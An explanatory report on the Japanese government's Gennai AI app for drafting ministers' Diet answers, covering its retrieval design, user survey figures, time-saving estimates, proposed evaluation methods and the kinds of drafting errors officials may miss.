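Nishimura's one-line question leaves little to summarise. A useful analysis would point out that it calls for the minister's opinion as well as figures, and that the Supreme Court does the hiring. It might also list what "a view on the vacancies" could cover, such as their cause, their effect on trials, or whether the courts need so many posts at all. The official has to check the analysis against the notice, because a misreading here would misdirect both the search and the draft.

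The next function helps with the question briefing by listing what the official should confirm about the purpose and background of the question. For Nishimura's question, the list might look like this:

- Does the member want to know why the posts are empty, or whether trials are suffering?
- Does the member have particular figures in mind, and for which year?
- Will the member bring up the 2025 resolution and the idea of cutting more posts?
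- Is the member also going to question someone from the Supreme Court?

The official still has to ask the member's office. If the office has marked the notice "no enquiries", the list can only show which readings the ministry needs to prepare for. An official who has handled court staffing for years would think of most of these points anyway, so the function is probably more useful to someone who joined the section last month.

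### The document library

Officials add past answers, lists of expected questions with prepared replies, and other papers to the document library. The AI searches the library, analyses what it finds and organises the results for the official.

For Nishimura's question, the search would have to find the vacancy table, the 2025 resolution and the two old exchanges. The 2016 answer is the hardest to find because Justice Minister Mitsuhide Iwaki spoke of "judges" and of filling the authorised posts, but used neither "assistant judge" nor "vacancy". An official who searched ministers' speeches for those two terms would miss it. Yet it was one of the most useful sources for drafting the 2026 reply, because the reply's last paragraph closely follows Iwaki's sentence.

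It is unclear how much the library contains before officials add anything. Jiji lists Diet minutes among the app's sources, which suggests that they are built in, but 日本時事新聞 describes only officials registering material themselves. If the library starts empty, the app will give little help to a section that has not had time to fill it. Neither article explains whether one ministry can search papers that another has registered. Sharing would help ministries keep their answers consistent, but a ministry may not want other officials reading its prepared replies to awkward questions.

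The quality of the files matters too. If an official registered the scanned April sheet as it stands, the app would receive the jumbled digits for 2025. A person can work out the right numbers by subtraction, but the app might copy the wrong ones.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Systems of this kind usually use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes from them. The Digital Agency's app list of February 2026 includes two Gennai tools with "RAG" in their names, which answer questions about the government's supplies and travel expense systems. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government and a start-up, Public Technologies, also used RAG in a tool for drafting answers to the city's assembly. The answer app's functions fit this method well, but the launch coverage does not mention it. The steps described here therefore follow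 the usual design, and the agency may have done some of them differently.

Software begins by splitting every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A badly placed split can separate a statement from the context needed to understand it. Iwaki began his 2016 answer by referring to something he had just said, and he mentioned "this supplementary resolution" without naming it. A passage containing only his answer would not show which resolution he meant or what he had been asked. It therefore makes sense to keep each question in Diet minutes with its answer, and to label the passage with the date, committee and speakers.

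A separate model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train this model so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an official enters a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares its vector with all the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in q times the matching number in p. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the passage probably has little to do with the question.

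Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose Nishimura's question becomes (0.8, 0.6), Iwaki's answer becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an old answer about prison staff becomes (0.96, −0.28). All three have a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. Iwaki's answer scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the prison answer scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60. Iwaki's answer ranks higher even though it contains neither of the question's key terms.

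Matching by meaning works less well for exact details. "Judge" and "assistant judge" are close in meaning, but they are different posts with different vacancy figures. Many systems therefore also run a keyword search and combine the results.

The software then adds the best passages, perhaps ten, to the model's instructions along with the official's question. The model writes its answer, typically under instructions to rely on those passages and to show which one supports each statement.

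The model can use the passages only while it handles that request, and it does not permanently learn anything from them. This is convenient for Diet work because an official can register a new paper at eight in the evening and use it in a draft a few minutes later, without anyone retraining the model. But the model can't use a passage that the search missed. It may fill the gap with something from its training, and the instructions do not reliably prevent this.

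The launch coverage leaves out how the app splits and ranks documents, how many passages it passes to the model, and whether the drafts link each sentence to a source. Those links may matter most to an official who has to check a draft late at night.

### How the older app differs

Gennai's older app for finding past answers searches only the Diet's minutes and handles the vocabulary problem differently. Digital Agency staff have had it since May 2025, according to the agency's August 2025 usage report.

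The Digital Agency demonstrated the app with a question about whether a baby's My Number Card, Japan's national identity card, needs a photograph. An official types the question in ordinary Japanese. The AI takes several search terms from it and adds synonyms, including "under 1 year old". It searches parliamentary minutes with different combinations of these terms, lists the exchanges it finds in order of relevance, and summarises them. In the demonstration, the top exchanges had a relevance score of about 90 percent, and the summary stated that only children under one can have a card without a photograph. The score is used to rank the exchanges and does not measure how likely the summary is to be correct.

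The older app finds better words to search for, whereas the usual RAG design compares meanings directly. The older app is still a form of RAG under the broad definition, because a language model writes its summary from documents that a search has found, although the agency doesn't call it RAG.

For Nishimura's question, the older app would probably search for "judge" as well as "assistant judge", and "filling posts" as well as "vacancy", so it might find both Iwaki's answer and Saito's. It would not find a table that existed only in the ministry's files, or write a reply for the minister.

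Officials also use the older app to get an overview of a subject. In another of the agency's examples, someone asks about the main recent issues in civil service reform, a subject that several committees discuss. The AI searches for terms such as civil servants' pay and personnel evaluation, and its summary includes recruitment, pay reform and long working hours. The answer app has a narrower purpose, which is to turn one lawmaker's question into an answer that a particular person can speak.

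Officials can also use another tool to search shorthand transcripts of Diet broadcasts, according to 日本時事新聞. The transcripts are presumably most useful for recent debates whose official minutes have not come out.

### Setting the style and writing drafts

Before the app writes anything, officials can register "answer policies", which shape the wording of its drafts. They can set different policies according to the speaker's position and organisation, the committee, and how detailed the answer should be.

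The Justice Ministry's sheets from 14 April show why it matters who is answering. On the same day that Nishimura was to question the minister, a member of the Japan Innovation Party wanted to ask the ministry's officials whether the law should set only a maximum number of court posts and leave the exact number to the Supreme Court's rules. The officials' answer was much more technical. They acknowledged that this would make staffing more flexible, but said somebody would have to forecast the courts' caseload years ahead. The ministry attached extracts from several laws and regulations. A minister could give the same answer, but it would be an odd reply to a request for a political leader's view.

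For Nishimura's question, an official might register a policy for a short answer by the justice minister that leaves hiring decisions to the Supreme Court. The app would then combine the policy with the question and the documents, and write a draft for the official to edit. It can also produce several drafts side by side. Three drafts for this question might differ as follows:

- **Decline:** The minister stresses the importance of the courts and leaves the vacancies to the Supreme Court.
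- **Give the figures:** The minister states that 182 of 842 posts were vacant in 2025, and then leaves the matter to the Supreme Court.
- **Discuss recruitment:** The minister declines to comment on hiring but describes what the ministry is doing to attract more people to the legal profession.

All three drafts would be consistent with the attached papers. But a minister who gives the figures provides the questioner with a headline, since more than a fifth of the posts were empty. A minister who talks about recruitment accepts part of the responsibility, as Saito did in 2023. The real officials chose to decline. Having three drafts at once makes the choice easier to see, but the official must then check all three.

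Sometimes the best draft mostly reuses an earlier answer. Nishimura also asked that day about strengthening the courts' staffing. Most of the ministry's reply repeats a November 2023 answer by Justice Minister Ryuji Koizumi almost word for word, so a good search would have found most of the text.

The app also adjusts its writing style to suit the purpose. Jiji names two settings: "policy explanation", which makes the direction of policy clear, and "political judgment", which reflects political considerations. Jiji gives no samples and does not explain what instructions the model receives. The settings may be ready-made answer policies or a separate function.

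In the "policy explanation" style, a draft for Nishimura's question might explain that the law fixes the number of posts, the Supreme Court fills them and the ministry is responsible for the law. In the "political judgment" style, it might begin with the minister's concern for people waiting for trials and avoid sounding critical of the courts. These examples are guesses. It is also unclear, especially in the second style, whose political judgment the draft reflects.

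### Follow-up questions and contradictions

Once there is a draft, the app suggests follow-up questions the lawmaker might ask. Past exchanges are a good source of these. After the minister declines to comment, Nishimura could repeat Shina's 2023 question about the link between the vacancies and the fall in applicants. She could also quote Saito's admission and ask whether the ministry has done enough since then. The 2025 resolution could prompt her to ask whether the government now wants to fill the empty posts or abolish them.

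A harder follow-up would be why the minister has no view on vacancies in posts whose number is fixed by a law that the minister's own ministry is responsible for. None of the attached exchanges contains that question, so the model would have to infer it from the weak point in the draft. According to the coverage, the function suggests questions, but it is unclear whether it also drafts the replies. An official could presumably enter each suggested question as a new one.

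Suggested questions can also carry over a mistaken premise. Shina said in 2023 that vacancies were increasing, but the ministry's table shows that they fell from 182 in 2021 to 166 in 2023. He may have had a longer period in mind, so the official would need to find out which years he meant before preparing a reply.

The contradiction check compares the draft with reference material and past answers. In the usual design, the software gives the model the draft and the related passages, and instructs it to point out conflicts. With a draft like the real April reply, there are two differences that a careful check might report:

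- Saito declined to comment because hiring was a matter for the Supreme Court. The 2026 reply gives that reason and adds the independence of the courts.
- Iwaki expected the courts to work on filling the authorised posts. The 2026 reply mentions securing the necessary staff, but not filling the posts.

The extra reason seems harmless. The missing phrase could be deliberate, because the committee had by then asked the Supreme Court to consider cutting posts, or it could just be shorter wording. The sheet does not explain the change. Both statements can be true, so a check that looks only for direct contradictions would pass it. If the check reported every change of wording, officials would soon stop reading the warnings. The launch coverage doesn't describe how much the wording must change before the agency's check reports it.

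Numbers need checking against the latest source as well as old answers. For example, a sentence saying that vacancies are falling would match the table's figures up to 2023, but not those for 2024 and 2025. If the library held only the older figures, the check would miss the error.

### From a draft to a finished answer

The official can export the draft as a Word file. People still have to reach agreement with other ministries and settle the final text.

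The April reply probably needed little agreement from other ministries, because it concerns the Justice Ministry and the courts. But it describes what the courts intend to do, so a cautious official would want to know that the Supreme Court agreed with the description. A reply that promised to make legal careers more attractive could involve the education ministry, which is responsible for universities.

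A named official in the ministry takes responsibility for the sheet. On the April sheets, this is the head of the division that deals with the judicial system, whose name appears at the end. If more senior staff then edit the Word file, they presumably do so outside the app, so its contradiction check won't cover their changes unless an official puts the new version back in.

Officials can return a finished draft to the document library as source material for later answers. The app files it under past answers and expected questions, so the library should become more useful with each session. Officials would be wise to compare the draft with the minutes first, because the app may otherwise present wording that no minister used as a past answer.

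## What do the tests show, and how much time could the app save?

The Digital Agency does not appear to have published any measurement of the time the answer app saves. It has reported that most officials who tried the prototype want to use it, and that regular users of Gennai as a whole think they save almost two hours a week. On fairly generous assumptions, the app might let ministries finish their answers about an hour earlier, but still after midnight.

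### The development tests

NTT Docomo Business began work on the app in April 2026 under a contract with the agency. Through an open call, the agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries and agencies to evaluate the app during development. They commented on the screen layout, ease of use and the functions they needed, and the agency had acted on some of their suggestions by the launch, according to 日本時事新聞.

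The agency also held a workshop from 14 to 16 July, where 39 younger officials from 15 ministries and agencies evaluated the prototype. About 80 percent of those who answered a survey after trying the prototype said they wanted to use it. The newspaper does not give the number of replies, and it is unclear whether they came from the workshop, the 102 experienced officials or both.

This is decent evidence that officials are willing to use the app, since people who write Diet answers for a living could easily have found the drafts useless. But the evaluators had answered an open call, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and the agency had adopted ideas from some of them.

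An official may also want a tool that saves no time, because correcting a poor draft at 11 at night can feel easier than starting from a blank page. To find out whether the app is faster, the agency would have to time how long officials take to answer similar questions with and without it. Somebody would also have to check the drafts against the sources for accuracy.

The current trial is a better test because officials are using the app on real questions with deadlines. But the agency does not seem to have explained how it will measure the app's effectiveness, ease of use or output quality. No usage figures or interim results had appeared by early December. The Digital Agency's main English page on Gennai lists the launch of the prototype and nothing later about the app. That is only weak evidence that the agency has published nothing more, since the page also leaves out a large user survey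 that the agency published on the same day.

The Digital Agency's development project runs until March 2027, so a full evaluation may come out after ministries start using the finished app in January.

### What Gennai's users reported

That survey covers Gennai as a whole, and the agency ran it before the answer app opened. Between 21 August and 18 September, 6,439 officials filled in an online form with 22 questions. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). Respondents used Gennai as follows:

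| Use of Gennai | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10.4% |
| 3–4 times a week | 711 | 11.0% |
| 1–2 times a week | 1,698 | 26.4% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

The often-quoted figure of 31.2 percent for those who rarely or never used Gennai combines the "hardly ever" and "registered but never used it" groups. Including unregistered officials, 52 percent of respondents did not use it every week.

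The agency asked only the 3,078 weekly users about satisfaction and time saved. Of these, 71.7 percent were satisfied, although most of them chose "somewhat satisfied" and only 16 percent chose "very satisfied". Among the same weekly users, 54.4 percent felt that Gennai saved them at least an hour a week on the work they used it for.

The agency's estimate of 1.83 hours a week comes from the same people. They chose from ranges such as "1 to 3 hours", and the agency replaced each range with its midpoint. It counted "10 hours or more" as exactly 10, and both "almost no change" and "don't know" as zero. The published shares reproduce its result:

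| Reported change per week | Share of weekly users | Hours assumed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours or more saved | 3.2% | 10 | 0.320 |
| 5–10 hours saved | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.390 |
| 3–5 hours saved | 10.9% | 4 | 0.436 |
| 1–3 hours saved | 35.1% | 2 | 0.702 |
| Almost no change, or don't know | 44.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 hours added | 0.6% | −2 | −0.012 |
| 3 hours or more added | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |
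| **Total** | | | **1.833** |

The answers are too imprecise to justify the second decimal place. "Almost no change" covered any change of less than an hour in either direction. If everybody's true figure were at the least favourable end of the range they chose, the average would be about 0.9 hours. At the most favourable end, it would be about 2.8. Both averages count "10 hours or more" as 10 and "don't know" as zero. The 8.4 percent of users who reported saving at least five hours account for 39 percent of the total.

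Some news reports applied these figures to too many people. About 1,670 people, or 26 percent of all respondents, saved at least an hour a week, but Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) gives the share as over half. If everyone who did not use Gennai weekly saved nothing, the average across all 6,439 respondents would be about 53 minutes a week instead of 110.

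### Who answered the surveys

Respondents to the 2026 survey were probably more interested in Gennai than the average official, since officials who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. Of the respondents, 79 percent had registered for Gennai. In September, only about 75,000 of the 180,000 officials in the trial (42 percent) had registered, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のシステム経費、4年で4割増の1兆300億円 財政審「源内」の重複投資も指摘* (2026). Part of this gap may exist because the survey went to organisations that were already using Gennai.

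The bias was easier to see in 2025, when Gennai was open only to the agency's own staff. The Digital Agency's August 2025 usage report includes a survey and computer records of use. In the survey, 80 of 110 respondents (73 percent) said they used Gennai daily or several times a week. According to the records, no more than 385 of about 1,200 staff (32 percent) used it at all in any one week.

In the same 2025 survey, 79.1 percent said Gennai made their work more efficient, and average satisfaction was 3.7 out of 5. But according to the records, 178 of the staff who used Gennai between May and July did so fewer than five times, while 184 used it at least 100 times. Half of the agency's division heads never used it. The models were older then, and several people complained that they were worse than the AI they used at home, so the 2025 results are mainly of historical interest.

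Another reason not to apply the 2026 results directly to the answer app is that 3,972 of the 6,439 respondents worked in regional offices, while headquarters staff write most Diet answers. The agency could help by publishing separate results for officials who do Diet work.

### Why the saved time may not shorten the day

Gennai's users already find it helpful for drafting text and finding information, the answer app's two main jobs. When asked how their work had improved, 1,498 of the 3,078 weekly users said they could produce a first draft quickly, which was the most common answer. 1,059 said they could find the information they needed in large amounts of text.

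But 949 had received inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 627 had spent effort correcting output they could not use as it stood. The time savings users report should already exclude time spent on corrections, but users may forget some of that time and overstate the saving.

Officials also don't necessarily go home when they finish a task early. According to 日本時事新聞, some respondents said their total hours had changed little because they spent the time saved on more thorough work or on jobs they hadn't been able to do before. One respondent worried that offices would give people who could use AI the work of those who couldn't or wouldn't. For Diet answers, a section that finishes its draft early might prepare for six follow-up questions instead of three, which would leave the minister better prepared but wouldn't get the officials home any earlier.

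One way to check the time saving is to compare weekly users' overtime with that of similar colleagues who don't use Gennai. Saving 1.83 hours a week adds up to about 86 hours over 47 working weeks. National civil servants worked an average of 224 hours of overtime in fiscal 2025, up from 219 in fiscal 2022, according to 日本時事新聞. If weekly users normally work the average amount of overtime and turned the whole saving into shorter days, their overtime would fall by more than a third, which should be large enough to show up in the comparison.

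The agency plans a second survey for about January 2027, mainly to see what has changed since it introduced AI agents. If the agency again asks officials only for their impressions, the second survey will have the same weaknesses as the first.

### What other studies found

British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, produced conflicting results. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day in a late 2024 trial with about 20,000 civil servants. This is close to Gennai's 110 minutes a week, which is 22 minutes a day over a five-day week. A weakness of both surveys is that they relied on users' own estimates of the time saved.

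The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial with 1,000 licences over the same months and was more sceptical. It found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, though 72 percent of users were satisfied, almost the same share as for Gennai.

The department also watched people carry out set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. A Diet answer involves summarising old documents and getting figures right, so the app may save time on the summaries but lose some on the figures.

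In a later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions compared Copilot users with colleagues who did not have it, and estimated that the tool saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate stronger than the 26-minute figure, but the department still relied on what staff said about their own time.

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. AI programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to time the work rather than rely on users' estimates.

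Better evidence on writing comes from a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own fields and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Today's models write much better, but the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes and didn't involve searching old parliamentary answers or getting another ministry's agreement.

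### How much earlier could ministries finish?

In this year's survey by the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, an average of 419 minutes passed between the last possible start and the last finished answer. The survey doesn't break that time down, so any estimate of the app's effect depends on guesses. The estimate here is only an illustration.

Suppose that searching and drafting fill 40 percent of the window, and the app halves the time they take. Officials then spend an extra 20 minutes checking what the AI has written. The calculation is:

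minutes saved = (W × s × r) − c

If search and drafting take up 40% of the 419-minute window, the app halves that work, and checking adds 20 minutes, the app would save about 64 minutes (419 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 20). The average finish would move from 01:27 to 00:23.

Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Case | Search and drafting | Cut by the app | Extra checking | Minutes saved | Average finish |
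|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 40% | 50% | 20 min | 64 | 00:23 |
| Cut as in the ChatGPT experiment | 40% | 40% | 20 min | 47 | 00:40 |
| More checking | 40% | 50% | 60 min | 24 | 01:03 |
| Less search and drafting | 20% | 50% | 20 min | 22 | 01:05 |
| Less search and drafting, more checking | 20% | 50% | 60 min | −18 | 01:45 |
| Very favourable | 60% | 70% | 20 min | 156 | 22:51 |

The 40 percent share may be too high, because the economy ministry's timetable allows only 90 minutes out of four hours (37.5 percent) for searching, drafting and the central secretariat's approval together.

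In the main example, the app would have to remove about 64 percent of the search and drafting time, instead of half, to bring the average finish forward to midnight. Even if it did all that work instantly and nobody had to check the result, the finish would be 22:39, because the other 251 minutes would remain. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

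### Waiting and approval

The formula assumes that every minute saved on the draft brings the finish forward by a minute, but often it won't. If an official sends a draft to another ministry at 22:26 instead of 23:30, and the person who has to agree to it is in a briefing until midnight, the official waits 64 minutes longer and the answer is finished no earlier.

Answers can also have to wait for approval. A manager who spends 10 minutes on each of 15 answers needs two and a half hours, however fast the drafts arrive. If the manager reads AI drafts more carefully and spends 12 minutes on each, the 15 answers take three hours.

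The bureau's figure also depends on when the last answer of the evening is finished. If the app saves 30 minutes on each of 20 answers, officials save ten hours of work. But different sections write their answers at the same time, so the ministry finishes at most 30 minutes earlier. If the last answer is delayed by a dispute over wording, the ministry may finish no earlier. The people who wrote the other 19 could still go home sooner, provided their managers let them. Staff could therefore benefit even if the average finish time barely changes.

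The app could also save time outside searching and drafting. A draft that already matches earlier answers may need fewer corrections during approval, and removing one 45-minute round of changes would raise the saving in the main example from 64 to 109 minutes. A better question briefing might stop a section from preparing answers nobody needs. But if the app offers three drafts, senior staff may spend time debating which to use. These effects could be as large as the time saved on drafting.

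### What a sound test would measure

The government is under some pressure to produce better numbers. On 20 November the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, recommended that the government quantify Gennai's effects, such as reductions in work. It also saw signs of duplicated investment, because private services already offer some of the same functions. According to 日本時事新聞, the Cabinet also promised, in a plan adopted in July, to examine Gennai's value for money before regular use begins.

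A sound test of the app would need a fair comparison group. If officials decide when to use the app, they may choose it for easy questions, which would make it look faster than it is. Assigning questions to the app at random would avoid this.

The comparison group should keep the tools officials already have, including Gennai's chat and the older search app, because a comparison with officials who use no AI would exaggerate what the new app adds. In May, the digital minister delivered an answer drafted with Gennai, Digital Today reported. In the user survey, 994 of the 3,361 officials who weren't weekly users said they regularly used other AI services.

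For each answer, the ministry would record when:

- the question reached the right section
- the first full draft was ready
- the official finished checking it
- other ministries agreed to the wording
- the last person approved it

These times would replace the guess of 40 percent with a measure of how much of the window the app can affect. Officials would also have to log the minutes they worked, because someone waiting for a reply may be doing something else. The test should also count the time managers and other ministries spend, because a section could otherwise look faster by sending them weaker drafts to fix.

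The number of answers needed is manageable. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group, giving an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

n = 16 × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of drafting times, which measures how widely they vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 60 minutes and d is 20 minutes, the agency needs 16 × 3,600 / 400, or 144 answers in each group. Ministries received about 40 question notices per calendar day during this year's budget debates, so about a week would supply enough for both groups. Answers from the same office tend to resemble one another, so a real test would need more.

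Measuring the app's effect on when the last answer is finished is harder, because a single answer written without the app can keep a whole ministry waiting. To measure this, the agency would have to assign the app at random to whole ministries or committee days. Comparing this autumn with last spring would not work, because the spring survey covered the busier budget season.

Faster drafts are of little use if they contain more mistakes, so reviewers should check a sample of the first drafts and the approved texts without knowing which answers involved the app. They should count wrong figures, unsupported statements and unintended changes of position. The agency should also record which model and app version produced each draft, since it plans to revise the app before January.

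## How can a draft go wrong, and will officials catch the error?

A draft answer can contain a false figure, repeat an abandoned policy or answer a question the lawmaker did not ask. The Digital Agency's main safeguard is a rule that officials must check the app's output. Comparing a draft with its sources will expose some errors, but it won't reveal a document the search missed. Experiments also suggest that people often accept wrong suggestions from a machine, even when they could have checked them.

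### Six kinds of error

The simplest error is a made-up fact or figure. In a hypothetical example, a lawmaker asks what share of evacuation shelters have air conditioning. The document library has a figure for school gymnasiums but none for shelters, and the draft gives a made-up figure of 62 percent for shelters. An official who looks for that number in the library won't find it. The error is harder to see if the draft presents the gymnasium figure as the shelter figure, because that number is in the library.

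A draft can also cite a real past answer but misstate what the minister said. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agriculture minister said in 2022 that the government would "consider" extending a fuel subsidy to small fishing boats. The draft gives the correct date and committee but describes the answer as a promise to extend the subsidy. An official who only confirms that the 2022 answer exists will miss the error. To catch it, someone has to read the minister's words, preferably with the question that prompted them.

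A draft can repeat an answer that was correct when a minister gave it but is now out of date. In a hypothetical case, ministers said for years that foreign students had to renew a permit annually, and the rule changed this spring to every two years. A draft that copies the old answer would misstate the current policy even though the quotation is accurate. It may even be consistent with nearly everything in the library when checked for contradictions. Just after the 2014 change in policy on collective self-defence, a search would have found 33 years of outdated answers and the one Cabinet decision that replaced them. Putting the newest document first helps, but it can also place a minister's recent offhand remark above a Cabinet decision, which has more authority.

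The app may also miss a relevant document because nobody registered it. For example, a senior official might tell a committee one afternoon that the ministry will review a subsidy. If the minutes are not out by the next morning and the official's section has not added the statement to the library, the app could draft an answer saying there are no plans for a review, and every source attached to the draft would support that. A manual search of the minutes wouldn't find the statement either.

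The app can misread the intention behind a question. For example, if a lawmaker's notice said only "on school lunches", the app might draft a good answer about rising food costs when the lawmaker wanted to discuss a child's allergic reaction. The figures would be correct and the old answers relevant, so an official would realize the draft was useless only from the question briefing or the local news.

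Finally, the checker may miss a contradiction. In an invented draft, the environment minister promises to clean up 1,000 polluted sites between April 2027 and March 2030. An earlier answer says the ministry can handle 150 sites a year, which comes to only 450 over those three years. Because the two statements don't directly contradict each other, a checker that looks for conflicting statements could miss the shortfall, which an opposition lawmaker would notice by doing the arithmetic.

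### When a draft becomes a precedent

The library keeps saved drafts, which nobody has delivered, in the same category as past answers that ministers gave in the Diet.

In the fishing boat example, an official saves the draft with the false promise in the library and exports a copy to Word. At 11 p.m., a division head changes "promised" to "said it would consider" in the Word copy. The minister reads out the corrected version, but nobody corrects the library copy. In February, another official asks the app about fuel subsidies, and the search returns the uncorrected draft. The new draft repeats the promise, and the contradiction check finds no conflict because the old draft says the same thing. If the official saves the new draft too, the library will hold two documents containing the false promise.

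The error comes back because the search finds it, and deleting the bad file would stop it, if someone knew which file to delete.

The search may even favour such files. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Sunhao Dai et al., 2024) found that search models that match by meaning tended to rank AI-written text above human text with similar content. Search models have changed since then, and the agency would need to test its own. Even a small preference would matter, because an AI draft could rank above the minutes of the exchange it summarises.

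The most reliable safeguard is to replace each saved draft with the official minutes once they are available. If the lawmaker never asked the expected question, the minutes will contain no answer to replace the draft. That draft needs a label, such as "prepared but not delivered", that stays with the text in later search results. The search could leave out undelivered text unless an official asks for it, and the contradiction check should never count it as a past answer. None of these controls appear in the launch coverage.

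### How often do such systems make mistakes?

The Digital Agency does not appear to have published an error rate for the app. The closest evidence comes from legal research, where AI systems must also find the right passage in a large archive and accurately state what it means.

The best-known study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), is partly out of date because it tested tools in 2024. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to commercial research tools that write answers from retrieved documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on 17 percent of questions and Westlaw's on 33 percent, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval therefore helped a great deal, but lawyers would still need to check the sources.

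Anyone preparing a Diet answer would recognize two of the examples. Westlaw's tool produced a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The LexisNexis tool gave an abortion law standard that the Supreme Court had already overturned.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but they still depend on what the search finds. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), Abdur-Rahman Butler and Umar Butler tested three search models with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 100 difficult questions and 4,876 passages from a criminal law handbook for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. The choice of search model affected the results more than the choice of language model, and the best search model raised the share of correct answers by 17.5 percentage points on average. Many apparent hallucinations began with a failed search. The best search model comes from the Butlers'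 own company, so its lead deserves some caution, but the finding about failed searches is plausible. If it holds for Diet answers, a better-stocked library could improve the drafts more than a better language model.

Errors are also common outside law. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four consumer chatbots to questions about the news. They found serious problems with sources in 31 percent of the answers, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 percent. The study covered 14 languages, but not Japanese. The chatbots also searched the open web, which is harder than searching a ministry's files.

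None of these percentages can be used as the answer app's error rate. They also need to be compared with human error rates, because officials make mistakes in drafts they write themselves. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. The tools scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69 percent. An AI draft could well contain fewer errors than a tired official's own draft, but the official may be worse at finding them because they didn't choose the words or read the sources while drafting.

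### The checking rule

The agency does not guarantee that the app's output is accurate. As 日本時事新聞 reports, officials must not adopt the information or drafts as they stand. They have to compare them with the source material and check three things:

- whether the facts are correct
- whether the answer is consistent with past answers and government policy
- whether the wording is appropriate

The Gennai standards require people to check, correct and if necessary stop the AI's work at suitable points, according to 春夏冬. They also tell officials not to avoid AI excessively and to use it actively in their daily work.

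If officials follow the rule carefully, it should catch the invented figure, the false promise to fishing boats and, if the checker knows current policy, the outdated permit rule. It is much less likely to catch the unregistered statement and the misread question, because the check starts from the draft and its source documents. To find those errors, an official has to know the subject well enough to ask what is missing.

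A long approval chain doesn't guarantee accuracy, because later readers may assume that earlier ones checked the facts. Suppose the app had drafted one answer for each of the 1,585 question notices in this year's survey, and one draft in ten, or about 159, contained a serious error. An official who caught 80 percent of these errors would miss about 32. A second official who was just as careful and started afresh would reduce that to about six. But if the second official read only for tone, most of the 32 could reach the minister. All the rates in this example are guesses.

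### How well do people check a machine?

People check an AI's answers poorly when those answers are worded confidently, according to experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and controlled whether an AI assistant's answers were right. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

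Another of the experiments added a time limit. A correct assistant offset some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, but a wrong one still reduced accuracy. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not eliminate this effect. The effect may differ in size among officials, who have much more to lose than people solving puzzles because their minister may have to correct the record. But officials at their desks don't get immediate feedback.

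Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82 and 46 percent of the time. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram, but an official who sees only a finished paragraph has less evidence to check it against.

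The evidence doesn't clearly show that tired people check worse. Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) had people manage a simulated control system with an automated aid, once in the daytime and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The sleepless participants checked the aid more carefully, apparently because they knew they were impaired, but as a result they did worse on a second, simultaneous task.

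An official with one draft at 1 a.m. might therefore check it well, but one with six drafts, a ringing phone and another ministry waiting for a reply may be more likely to miss an error. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found that neither training nor instructions could prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. The agency's rule is also an instruction, so it may not be enough to prevent this.

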